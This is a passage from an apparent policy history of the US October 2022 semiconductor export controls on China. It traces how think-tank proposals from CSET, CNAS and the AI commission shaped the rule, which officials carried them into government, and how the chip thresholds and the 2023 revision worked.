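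On chips, the commission was even more cautious than CSET. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably substantially damage the American chip industry. It proposed only two requirements for sellers of the most powerful AI chips. They would have to certify that Chinese buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and they would have to report to BIS every quarter how many chips they had sold and to whom.

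The commission knew that controls on particular uses would not keep the chips from the Chinese army. It wrote that they "will not be effective at preventing technology transfer to determined adversaries" and could only deter American companies from knowingly helping with abuses. Khan's plan depended on separating dangerous buyers from harmless ones, but the commission, which included CSET's own director, thought a determined state could get round such rules. It did not conclude, as BIS did the following year, that the chips should not be sold to anyone in China.

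The blueprint also helps explain why outside research might have mattered so much. The 2018 law had ordered the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed controls. By March 2021 the department had not named one, and its expert committee on the subject had not met between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission said the responsible departments lacked the technical staff to design good controls, which would have made a ready-made analysis of lithography machines more useful to them.

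Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the commission with a lasting influence on policy and on who carried it out. That claim fits the equipment controls better than the chip ban, which the commission had advised against. The October 2022 controls covered chips, computers and machines. Transformer also lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but the rules did not cover them.

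### CNAS before the controls

CNAS welcomed the commission's interim report within two days. On 17 December 2019 it published its own plan, *The American AI Century*, with Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, as lead author. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former head of CNAS, wrote the foreword. *The American AI Century* called for "multilateral export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment" because China wanted to make advanced chips itself. It described cooperation as necessary because other leading equipment makers were in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands.

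This was one of more than twenty recommendations, most of which concerned domestic measures, such as spending $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025 and admitting more skilled immigrants. The hardware section also included a proposal for a group of allied countries that would share the cost of new chip factories. In 2020 Rasser wrote further CNAS reports on a technology alliance of democracies and on the unintended effects of export controls.

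CNAS supported equipment controls two and a half years before its first large AI grant from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's earlier AI grants to CNAS were for other work, mainly Danzig's. The 2022 grant may have helped CNAS do more on the subject, but it can't explain why CNAS took this position in 2019.

### "Why now?"

After the controls came out, Rasser and Kevin Wolf defended them in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, published on 13 December 2022. Wolf was a trade lawyer and CSET fellow who had run export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. Open Philanthropy was by then a major funder of both men's think tanks. Rasser and Wolf asked why the government had acted in October instead of waiting.

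They explained the purpose of the rule more bluntly than BIS had. They wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was a security risk in itself, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". CSET's main papers had recommended selling chips to ordinary Chinese customers, so the policy of denial Wolf was defending was stricter than what his colleagues had proposed.

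One reason they gave for the timing was that better chips were about to be released. Nvidia's H100, a big improvement on the A100, came out in October 2022, and Chinese companies could have bought it if there had been no rule.

Critics argued mainly that the US should have saved its strongest measure for bargaining. The compute needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in five years, and a threat to cut off chips would then frighten China much more than it did in 2022. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could be sure the trend would last, and that waiting could waste the advantage if compute soon mattered less. The cost of training gave researchers a strong reason to find methods that used less data and computing power. Chinese developers could also rent computers abroad, which the new rule still allowed.

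Later events have weakened this argument. A company trying to match the largest models needs far more compute now than in 2022, so the threat would probably have been stronger a few years later, as the critics said. Rasser and Wolf could have made a better case for acting early by pointing out that a buyer who expects a ban will stock up. ASML's Chinese customers did this while the Dutch government delayed its controls on immersion machines. AI chips also keep working for years, so every good chip sold to China before a ban would have made the ban less effective.

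Critics also thought the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. Rasser and Wolf accepted that Beijing would try harder, but wrote that "China cannot will its way to autarky". China had missed the targets it set in 2015, and corruption had held the industry back. They described the aim as stopping China's factories short of the 16 and 14 nm generations. SMIC had already made chips beyond that point, including some at 7 nm, so the rule could only restrict how many it made.

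### Acting before the allies

Rasser's 2019 report treated allied cooperation as necessary, yet in 2022 he and Wolf defended a rule that the US had issued alone. They explained that American officials had been talking to the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office, without reaching an agreement. By restricting its own companies first, Washington showed it was willing to bear some of the cost. Rasser and Wolf thought this might persuade the Dutch, and that Japan was more sympathetic but would not act without the Dutch.

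The gamble had to succeed quickly. The rule restricted only American machines that had no foreign substitute yet, but Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, could develop substitutes within months. Chinese factories might then have had the same kinds of tools again in 2023.

ASM International expected its Chinese sales to fall by 40 percent because of the American rules. China accounted for about 16 percent of its revenue of roughly $1.7 billion, so the loss came to around

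$1.7 billion × 16% × 40% ≈ $109 million a year.

That is about 6 percent of the company's revenue. Rasser and Wolf suggested that new factories in the US could buy enough machines to make up for such losses. But they thought the Dutch also needed convincing that there was a danger, so they advised Washington to share more of its intelligence. The Dutch government was willing to block sales to the Chinese army, but not yet sales of machines that mostly make chips for commercial products. The informal agreement of January 2023 came soon after their article, so acting first seems to have worked on this point, although the Dutch were slow to carry it out.

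Rasser and Wolf thought the restriction on people was the rule's "quiet masterstroke". Advanced machines need constant servicing, and many of the engineers and executives who had built up China's chip industry were American citizens or residents. ASML and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took such staff off the affected work soon after the announcement. But Dutch or Japanese engineers could still do the same job, and the US was apparently not even asking its allies to stop them.

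The article also identified two gaps in the rule. One was chips like Nvidia's A800, announced in November 2022, which calculated about as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay within the new limits. Rasser and Wolf asked whether such chips could still train leading models. DeepSeek's later success with the H800, which was weakened in the same way, suggested that they could. The other gap was computing sold to China as an online service, which the October 2022 controls allowed unless the provider knew it was for developing weapons of mass destruction.

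### RAND's late arrival

RAND's part in the analysis behind the October 2022 controls was small. In 2020 its researchers told the US air force that America had a modest lead over China in AI, largely because of its strength in advanced semiconductors. But the detailed plans for using that strength came from CSET and the commission. Matheny took over RAND too late to change this before the rule came out. The later controversy about RAND concerns a different policy, the 2023 executive order on AI.

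RAND has worked much more on chips since then. In early 2024 its researchers examined ways to build export controls into the chips themselves, such as by making a processor run below full strength unless it received a new licence. In 2025 RAND researchers described how China's government supports every layer of its AI industry, from chips to finished products. This research covers how to improve the controls and how China is responding to them, so it belongs to the policy's history after 2022.

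### From writing the rules to enforcing them

CNAS also studied enforcement. In June 2025 it estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little was known about the scale of the smuggling. Even the upper end would be fewer than the half a million chips a year that the Trump administration had just agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import.

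In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025), Egan discusses that deal and argues that restrictions alone will not keep America ahead, because smuggling reduces its lead and tight limits on exports to friendly countries encourage them to look for other suppliers. Egan recommends stricter enforcement against China and more chips for six partner countries, including the Emirates, India and Brazil. The most advanced AI training would stay in the US and among its closest allies.

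The report thanks Open Philanthropy for its "generous support" and says that CNAS alone controls what it publishes. It recommends spreading large amounts of computing power to more countries, which people worried about AI catastrophe might well dislike, but it supports the controls on China. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying that his company's problem had never been money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in getting the bans lifted, but DeepSeek was also the critics' main example of a company that could manage without the best chips.

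By 2025 Open Philanthropy was paying for work on enforcing the controls. On 28 May the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that had worked on AI and national security since 2017, announced a project supported by the foundation. IST planned to investigate why companies fail to comply with the chip controls and to design an enforcement programme for several government agencies (IST, 2025). The announcement does not give the size of the grant.

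This purpose was more specific than that of the foundation's CSET funding, which was to give government better advice. Funding a project to strengthen enforcement makes sense only if the funder wants the controls to work. The grant therefore shows fairly clearly that the foundation supported the controls by 2025, but it came more than two and a half years after BIS wrote the rule.

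## How did the researchers come to make the policy?

Several of the researchers who had called for controls on chipmaking machines joined the Biden administration in 2021 and helped turn the idea into a rule by October 2022. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen give a detailed account in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously. A 2026 study of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, draws on interviews with 33 former officials.

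The two accounts mostly agree but are not independent. Carnegie repeatedly cites The Wire China, and much of what it adds about the chip controls comes from two unnamed former White House officials. Its acknowledgements name Sullivan, Chhabra and the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, but not Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo or Alan Estevez, who ran BIS. Estevez has given his own account in public interviews.

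### Five people and their posts

| Person | Before 2021 | In the Biden administration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET and member of the National Security Commission on AI | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, 2021 to mid-2022 | President of RAND from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) from 2021, later deputy assistant to the president | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
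| Saif Khan | CSET | Joined in 2021; a director for technology and national security at the NSC, and counsellor to the Commerce Secretary | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | Joined in 2021; a director for technology and national security at the NSC, then White House special adviser on AI | School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), Johns Hopkins University |
| Chris McGuire | Research director of the National Security Commission on AI | White House science office from 2021, then almost three years at the NSC | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank |

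Matheny's job spanned the NSC and the White House science office, so he oversaw technology policy at home and abroad. He left for RAND before the rule came out. Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate, and several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the policy. His job included getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said Chhabra's group used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

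Khan worked at both the NSC and the Commerce Department, which would later disagree. According to *Saif Khan*, his Institute for Progress profile, he was the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. While at the NSC, he was also a visiting professor at ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Buchanan, whose secondment is the subject of documents from 2026, was still in the White House near the end of Biden's term, when he spoke at the event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

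McGuire was a civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he says he moved to AI because he expected it to matter as much strategically this century as nuclear weapons did in the last.

### From the transition to October 2022

According to The Wire China, the group had instructions as early as the Biden transition to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment, and Sullivan backed them. The article does not say who gave the instructions, which makes the researchers' influence harder to judge. The administration may have already decided to restrict equipment and hired CSET's people for that reason.

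McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics staff, then worked out which chokepoints would be effective and which legal powers they could use. The most important power was one the Trump administration had already used against Huawei. Its first restrictions on the company, in 2019, had done much less damage than officials expected, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 Trump's officials closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. McGuire says the Biden administration changed the rule's scope, from cutting one company off from all chips made with American technology to cutting a whole country off from certain types.

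By the summer of 2021 the technology directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the NSC's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, approved it. Carnegie dates a first plan for the controls to late 2021, which fits a story in The Wire China. At a Christmas party that year, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the US wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later the US used the foreign direct product rule against Russia. Sullivan's China plan had helped to inspire that measure, and in September 2022 he cited the Russian sanctions as proof of what export controls could do.

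The plan later expanded from chipmaking machines to AI chips. The Wire China calls this a "critical extension" of the equipment controls but doesn't say when it happened. Flynn had recommended starting with machines in 2020, but the extension went well beyond what he or Khan had proposed in print.

The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, whereas Carnegie describes high-level deliberation that lasted until October. These accounts could both be right if Biden approved the policy in principle and his departments kept arguing about the details. Each side could quote Biden, who had asked for narrow controls, using phrases such as "be surgical", but had told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

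Officials kept the work fairly secret so that China would not learn how much they were planning. Carnegie reports that they informally consulted leading AI companies, but does not name the companies. Because of the secrecy, few outsiders could have objected, although Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard against restrictions.

Two events in the summer of 2022 added urgency. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, as Rasser and Wolf later argued they should. On 2 August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island in response. On 26 August the US government privately told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. One official told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the October rule, but another told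 The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to it. The plan was by then at least eight months old, and Estevez had told Congress about his China review in July, so the crisis could only have affected its timing.

In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez explained on 27 October why the US had gone ahead without Japan and the Netherlands. He said the allies kept asking whether America would have "skin in the game", and the rule was a "down payment". He expected a deal before foreign companies could develop substitutes for the 11 or so types of American tool that the rule restricted. In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately and gave them three arrows stitched together on cloth, after a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. The three countries reached an informal agreement by the end of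 the month.

Estevez gave a less flattering account of the diplomacy in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026). He said some governments preferred that the US invoke the foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating, because they could then blame Washington for their companies' lost sales.

### The dispute over dependence

Carnegie describes a disagreement within the administration about how far controls should go, with the NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments on one side, and the Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative on the other. The Treasury was the most vocal. Nobody in the administration seems to have opposed controls altogether.

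The Treasury's leaders, Janet Yellen and Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They expected China to catch up whatever the US did, and thought it would be easier to negotiate with over AI while it still relied on American technology. They believed that cutting China off would speed up its own chip industry, and that the US might then face a China that was just as capable and no longer dependent.

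The Treasury's argument in the White House debate was close to the case CSET had made earlier for selling chips to China, in a paper with the word "dependence" in its title. One of that paper's authors was by then in the group opposing the Treasury. CSET had wanted to withhold chipmaking machines. The Treasury may have disagreed, but Carnegie does not say whether it would have kept allowing their sale.

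Chhabra answers in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that Trump's actions against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE had already convinced Beijing that relying on America was a bad bet. He says China's habit in every industry was to "buy it until you can make it" and then drive out the foreign supplier. Estevez makes the same argument and calls the case for keeping China dependent "specious".

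The reply is a stronger answer to the Treasury than to Khan's original plan. Without the machines, China will struggle to make advanced chips however much it wants to, and will have to keep buying them. This made CSET's research useful to the NSC. Carnegie says critics expected China simply to make its own chips, and that the work of CSET and the commission showed how hard this would be without foreign equipment. But the same finding suggests that a ban on machines alone might have kept China dependent on foreign chips.

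A stronger reason for stopping the chip sales was that the US could not control who used the chips. Chhabra dates this problem to when Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public life. After that, he thinks, no Chinese technology company could refuse to help the security services. He says Chinese cloud companies already served those agencies and would obviously offer them AI too. Khan's plan had required harmless customers whom the US could tell apart from dangerous ones, and Chhabra no longer believed such customers existed.

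The NSC also had a technical reason to give up the old policy of staying two generations ahead, which officials called "n minus 2". According to Carnegie, they feared that China could link enough older chips together to match the computing power of new ones. Khan and Mann had calculated that this would be very expensive, but most officials assumed that China would find a way round the cost. Chhabra instead gives a historical reason, saying that the West never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind, and that the idea became popular only after the Cold War, when America had no great rival.

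Biden sided with the NSC. Carnegie's sources say he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The dispute and the lobbying still delayed the rule and made the rollout more cautious. Officials planned to update the limits every year.

Commerce was less united than this account suggests. Raimondo had chosen Estevez to run BIS. He had spent 36 years at the Pentagon and become its second most senior weapons buyer. He said in October 2022 that she had picked him partly because he looked at exports from a security point of view, and that BIS does not "balance trade with national security". This suggests that protecting sales was not her main concern.

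The clearest clash came a year later, when officials were revising the rule. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a weakened chip the company had made to comply with the 2022 limits. The White House and the other three departments refused. The Wire China attributes this account to one person, who also said Raimondo supported extending the controls to more countries. In December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Estevez, who defends the controls, says she meant the controls would work only for a limited time. This is a generous reading of her words, but it fits her record of pressing the Dutch and Japanese to do more.

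The two accounts conflict over how the equipment companies reacted. Carnegie says they were fairly supportive because they sold less to China than the chip companies did. The Wire China reports that the three largest American ones, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a lobbyist and flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters. One person familiar with their talks thought they had cleverly cooperated just enough to keep a great deal of their Chinese business. The Wire China's version is more plausible because China buys so much chipmaking equipment.

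### What the officials wanted to prevent

McGuire gives the fullest explanation of the thinking in 2021 and 2022. He and his colleagues theorized that AI would keep following the "scaling laws", the patterns researchers had found in how models improve with more training compute. If so, AI would soon become far more powerful, and whoever had the most chips would have the best AI. Small early restrictions would have large effects later, because each new generation of models would need more chips and being six months behind would become a greater disadvantage.

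Some of his colleagues were completely convinced of this at the time, he says, while he thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". CSET itself published doubts in January 2022, when Lohn and Musser argued that training runs could not keep growing as fast as they had.

McGuire says the doubts made no practical difference because the policy would be worthwhile "no matter what". That is true only if the policy does little harm even when AI disappoints. If AI did disappoint, the US would have lost chip sales, strained its alliances and pushed China towards self-sufficiency, all to protect a lead in a technology that mattered less than expected. The Treasury thought this harm was substantial.

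The officials also had different dangers in mind. McGuire mentions AI that would run military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than human commanders, fly autonomous weapons and determine whether hackers or defenders win. He also mentions the economic benefits of being in the lead. The Pentagon worried that China's army was catching up. Estevez saw AI chips much as he had seen radar. He believed American forces should always have better equipment than the enemy, and he wanted to slow China's military use of AI. In *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), from Covington, the law firm where he now works, he describes the concern as more about the AI that the chips make possible than about the chips themselves.

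Buchanan looked furthest ahead. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said the administration had been building a foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though it was "not going to arrive during our time in office". AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he expects transformative AI before the end of the decade.

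Carnegie goes further and says Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. Its footnote gives the title of a White House statement about Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping and a link to a consulting firm's explanation of AGI, but cites no interview. Buchanan's and McGuire's own words are better evidence of how officials thought about AGI, and they support the weaker claim that some officials thought it likely enough to plan for.

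Hindsight may have influenced all these interviews. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls, and anyone who had restricted AI chips in October 2022 would later want to have foreseen it. Buchanan at least can show that he did, because his 2020 paper on the AI triad used GPT-3 as its main example. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* also describes a small White House team that acted on scaling laws and compute before most people understood them.

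Chhabra admits that the public explanation differed from the main concern. Language models were "a big focus" in 2022, he says, but it was easier to tell people that the chips went into computers that design weapons and model nuclear explosions. This was true, but he doubts that such work used enough chips for the controls to affect it much. His interviewer guessed that weapons work used at most 2 percent of the chips. BIS mentioned both AI and weapons in its announcement, but left out the forecast that persuaded McGuire and Buchanan.

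At the CNAS event three weeks after the rule, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether officials had considered that the controls might hurt China's economy more than its military, if the goal was to prevent military advances. Estevez answered that national security would outweigh such effects and that the rule covered only the most advanced chips. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, thinks the military purpose is "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real contest is economic. Ball had no part in the 2022 decision, but economic advantage was among the reasons McGuire listed for it.

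These motives don't include the fear that led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, which was that people might lose control of advanced AI. Carnegie reports that AI safety entered the administration's talks with China only late in Biden's term. Some of the officials did share the foundation's expectation that AI might soon transform the world. They concluded from this that America should develop such AI well ahead of China, and people with no interest in AI catastrophe could accept that conclusion too.

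### After the White House

Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which supports the controls. They hold back its Chinese competitors, so his judgement of them is not disinterested. He says the company supports them because hardware will be America's advantage "for the next several years". In 2025 Anthropic also gave up some revenue when it stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies based in other countries. Buchanan and McGuire, who work for a university and a think tank, describe the thinking of 2022 much as he does.

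Khan has criticised proposals to loosen the controls. When President Trump suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its next leading chip, Khan said that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could compensate by using more chips. In April 2025, Trump fired David Feith, the senior director of the technology directorate, where the group had designed the policy, and his administration later closed the directorate. Estevez says that he and his former colleagues met at Stanford after leaving office to review their work on AI, and judged that one of the greatest risks was that Trump would relax the controls. The government has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which Estevez says he would have refused.

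## How closely did the October 2022 rule follow the proposals?

The October 2022 rule follows the proposals of CSET and the National Security Commission on AI closely on chipmaking machines but departs from them on AI chips and allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full text on 13 October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Much of it consists of definitions and numerical limits, so it shows what the government restricted more exactly than speeches or interviews do.

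### The chip threshold

A chip needs a licence for China if it meets two conditions at once: it calculates fast enough, and it exchanges data with other chips fast enough. To measure the first, BIS uses a score:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The first limit is 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. BIS counts bits because a chip can do more operations per second when each one is less precise. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both reach the limit. The second limit is a combined transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second for data moving into and out of the chip, excluding traffic with its working memory.

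The second condition singles out chips built to work together on training a large AI model. As CSIS explains, China could keep buying fast chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles.

According to its data sheet from NVIDIA, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same score:

312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992.

The data sheet also gives figures twice as high for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the rule doesn't count those. The A100's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 is therefore 4 percent above the first limit and exactly at the second, and BIS very probably chose the limits with this chip in mind. They don't appear to come from a think tank. Khan and Mann had defined a state-of-the-art chip by the size of its transistors, not by its speed.

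Nvidia was selling a replacement for the A100, the A800, within about a month. Euronews (2022) reported that the A800 moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second and otherwise looked like a repackaged A100. The rule also covers any chip that is "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock would not have been enough. Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. The A800's performance score was still about 4,992, but its transfer rate was below the one in the rule's second condition, so an ordinary sale needed no licence.

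The slower links would slow training only a little. Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 hours, and the chips spend 20 of those hours (an invented figure) passing data to each other. At two-thirds of the transfer rate, those 20 hours become 30, and the run takes 110 hours. A buyer could offset that with about a tenth more chips. The change protected a large business for Nvidia. According to Fortune (2023), the restrictions put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales that the company was expecting in August 2022.

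### Supercomputers, factories and people

The A800 was not completely free of controls, because the rule also restricts what goes into a supercomputer. BIS defines one as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The space is about 400 large server racks. An A100 manages at most 19.5 trillion calculations a second at 64 bits, so the number of chips that reaches the limit is

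100,000 trillion ÷ 19.5 trillion ≈ 5,130.

A seller who knew that a Chinese customer was building such a machine needed a licence even for chips below the main threshold. But the restriction depended on what the seller knew, and a customer could easily hide the machine from the seller by buying chips in small batches.

For chip factories, BIS set a limit for each main type of chip.

| Type of chip | The restrictions apply to factories in China that make |
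|---|---|
| Logic chips, which calculate | Chips of 16 or 14 nm or smaller, or with transistors that stand up from the surface instead of lying flat |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | Chips with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nm or less |
| NAND, used for long-term storage | Chips with 128 or more layers |

Anyone who knows that a factory exceeds one of these limits needs a licence to send it any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary. A seller who doesn't know what the factory makes still needs one for chipmaking machines, materials, software and technical data. CSIS points out that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm only that year, eight years after Intel, and that the rule blocked even old American machines for that production line. CSIS concludes that the US was trying to put the line out of business.

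BIS also added 11 types of machine to its control list, so sellers need a licence to supply them to any Chinese factory. All 11 deposit thin layers of material, mostly metals such as cobalt and tungsten, on a wafer. The additions include no lithography machines, which CSET had called China's top chokepoint, and none of the etching, implanting or inspection tools that Khan had proposed as the main alternatives. Advanced Chinese factories still lost access to American versions of those tools under the rule on what sellers may send them.

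The limits on Americans rest on an unusual legal argument. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS restrict what US citizens, residents and companies do abroad when it relates to dangers such as nuclear weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore announced that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Americans need a licence to ship or service equipment for such a factory, or to arrange its delivery. When a member of the public later warned that some engineers might give up their citizenship to keep working in China, BIS advised those engineers not to assume they could return to the United States.

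The rule contains three foreign direct product rules. Two are new: one for advanced chips and computers bound for China, and one for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. The third extends an existing rule to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, so they need a licence for a much wider range of foreign-made goods. The advanced chip rule also covers exports from China, so a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software needs a US licence to send the design to a factory abroad.

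That rule covers chips and computers but not chipmaking machines, and SMIC is not among the 28 organisations. ASML could therefore keep selling SMIC the machines that the Dutch government still allowed. BIS applied its strongest power to foreign chip factories but not to foreign toolmakers, whose governments it was still trying to persuade.

### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer-rate condition. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". From 17 November 2023, data centre chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of their transfer rate. The A800, which Chinese companies had been able to buy for about a year, scored about 4,992 and so needed one. In the same document, BIS told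 one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds don't contain one.

Removing one condition would have left another way round the rule, which was to buy more and smaller chips. BIS dealt with this by adding a measure of how much performance a designer packs into each square millimetre:

performance density = performance score ÷ chip area.

Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. A designer could split it into three chips that score 1,600 each, far below the old limit, but each would have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6. The revised rule requires a licence for any data centre chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, so all three would need one.

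The new limits still allow a chip that scores just under 2,400 if its density is below 3.2, which requires spreading its circuits over more than 750 square millimetres. Such a chip would be very large and have about half the score of an A100.

For mid-range chips, BIS adopted something close to the reporting that Khan and the commission had proposed for AI chips in general. A new exception lets companies sell these chips to China, but not to the military, after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object. BIS also asked for comments on requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, a step towards the vetting that Khan had suggested.

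The other changes widened the ban. BIS extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies located elsewhere but headquartered in China. BIS would normally approve applications for most of the other countries, so the requirement there was mainly a way to see where the chips were going.

### The rule beside the proposals

The table compares the October 2022 rule with what CSET and the commission had published by then.

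| Subject | Proposals | October 2022 rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls | Khan and the commission: presume denial for advanced lithography machines, with other tools as a second option | Presumes denial for 11 types of deposition tool, and for anything American that goes to an advanced Chinese-owned factory | Matching in aim and going further in scope, but without lithography |
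| Chip controls | Flynn and Khan: keep selling to ordinary buyers. The commission: certificates and reports | Presumes denial for every buyer in China above the threshold | Departing |
| End-user limits | Khan: cut off the state, supercomputing bodies, human rights violators and the army's partners | Tightens limits on 28 organisations and on supercomputers | Matching |
| Allied coordination | CSET: act with the Netherlands and Japan. The commission: act with them, but also alone | The US acts alone | Departing |
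| Treatment of US staff | Khan: control the technical data that foreign firms need for repairs | Requires Americans to get a licence for servicing and other support | Going further |
| Stated purpose | Military and human rights concerns, and in one passage unsafe AI | Weapons, military decisions and surveillance | Matching, except on AI safety |

The rule followed the proposals most closely in its treatment of factories. BIS would presumptively deny licenses to supply Chinese-owned factories but was more lenient with American- and allied-owned ones, much as Khan had advised. Khan thought 28 nm and 16 nm were the most sustainable limits, and BIS chose 16 nm, which he expected to cost toolmakers far less.

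The rule also avoids the harm to foreign researchers in American laboratories that Toner had warned about. The new licence requirements for China do not apply when a foreigner in the United States works with the controlled technology. BIS later added that its limits on Americans do not cover published information or basic research. These exemptions would have appealed to any official who had dealt with a university, so they are only mild evidence that BIS was listening to CSET.

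The country-wide chip ban is the largest departure. Flynn and Khan had wanted controls on machines first and controls on chips later, if at all. The government imposed both within two weeks. The rule also cut peaceful, commercial buyers off from the best chips, although Khan had wanted to keep them supplied. Apart from that, one could argue that the government only skipped a stage of Khan's plan, in which the machine controls were supposed to create the dependence that would make a chip ban effective.

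In its paperwork estimates, BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, of which 1,600 would come from the new controls on chips and computers and only 50 from the new list of machines. The number of applications is a poor measure of strategic importance, since one machine can matter more than a thousand chips, but it suggests that most of the companies' daily work with the rule would come from the half that CSET had not proposed.

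For chips below the threshold, the rule followed CSET's approach and excluded almost exactly the buyers that Khan wanted to exclude. An ordinary Chinese company could still buy a less powerful American chip, but the 28 organisations and anyone building a supercomputer could not. The 28 include national supercomputing centres, military-linked universities and SenseTime, an AI company that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2019 over abuses against Muslims in Xinjiang.

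BIS calls the chip control "unilateral" and promises to replace it if an international export control group adopts a similar one. This departs from CSET's advice that the government not act alone. The commission's 2019 report, however, recommended both "unilateral and multilateral export controls", particularly on chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm MassPoint PLLC. CSIS wrote that such ambitious aims would need "strategic cooperation among allies", and CNAS has recommended working with allies on deeper controls on chipmaking machines and their parts.

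### The reasons in the text

In the rule, BIS explains the reasons it gave in its announcement. It writes that China uses advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making" and to help with "weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that it uses AI tools to "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". BIS also objects to China being able to make advanced chips at home, the main concern of CSET's work on chipmaking machines.

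Like the announcement, the rule's explanation doesn't mention AI safety, and it includes nothing like Khan's idea of cutting off developers who build AI unsafely. BIS also had a legal reason to emphasize weapons, because it could not have restricted what Americans did with foreign equipment without a link to weapons of mass destruction.

The 2023 revision came closer to what McGuire and Buchanan say they had been thinking. BIS now wrote about "large dual-use AI foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses, and about the "frontier AI models" that chips just below the old limit could train. It still described the danger as what China's army could do with them. It came closest to expressing a wider fear when it replied "BIS agrees" to a public comment warning that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might "fall into the wrong hands" and threaten the whole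 world, though this concerned people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control.

### What a textual match can prove

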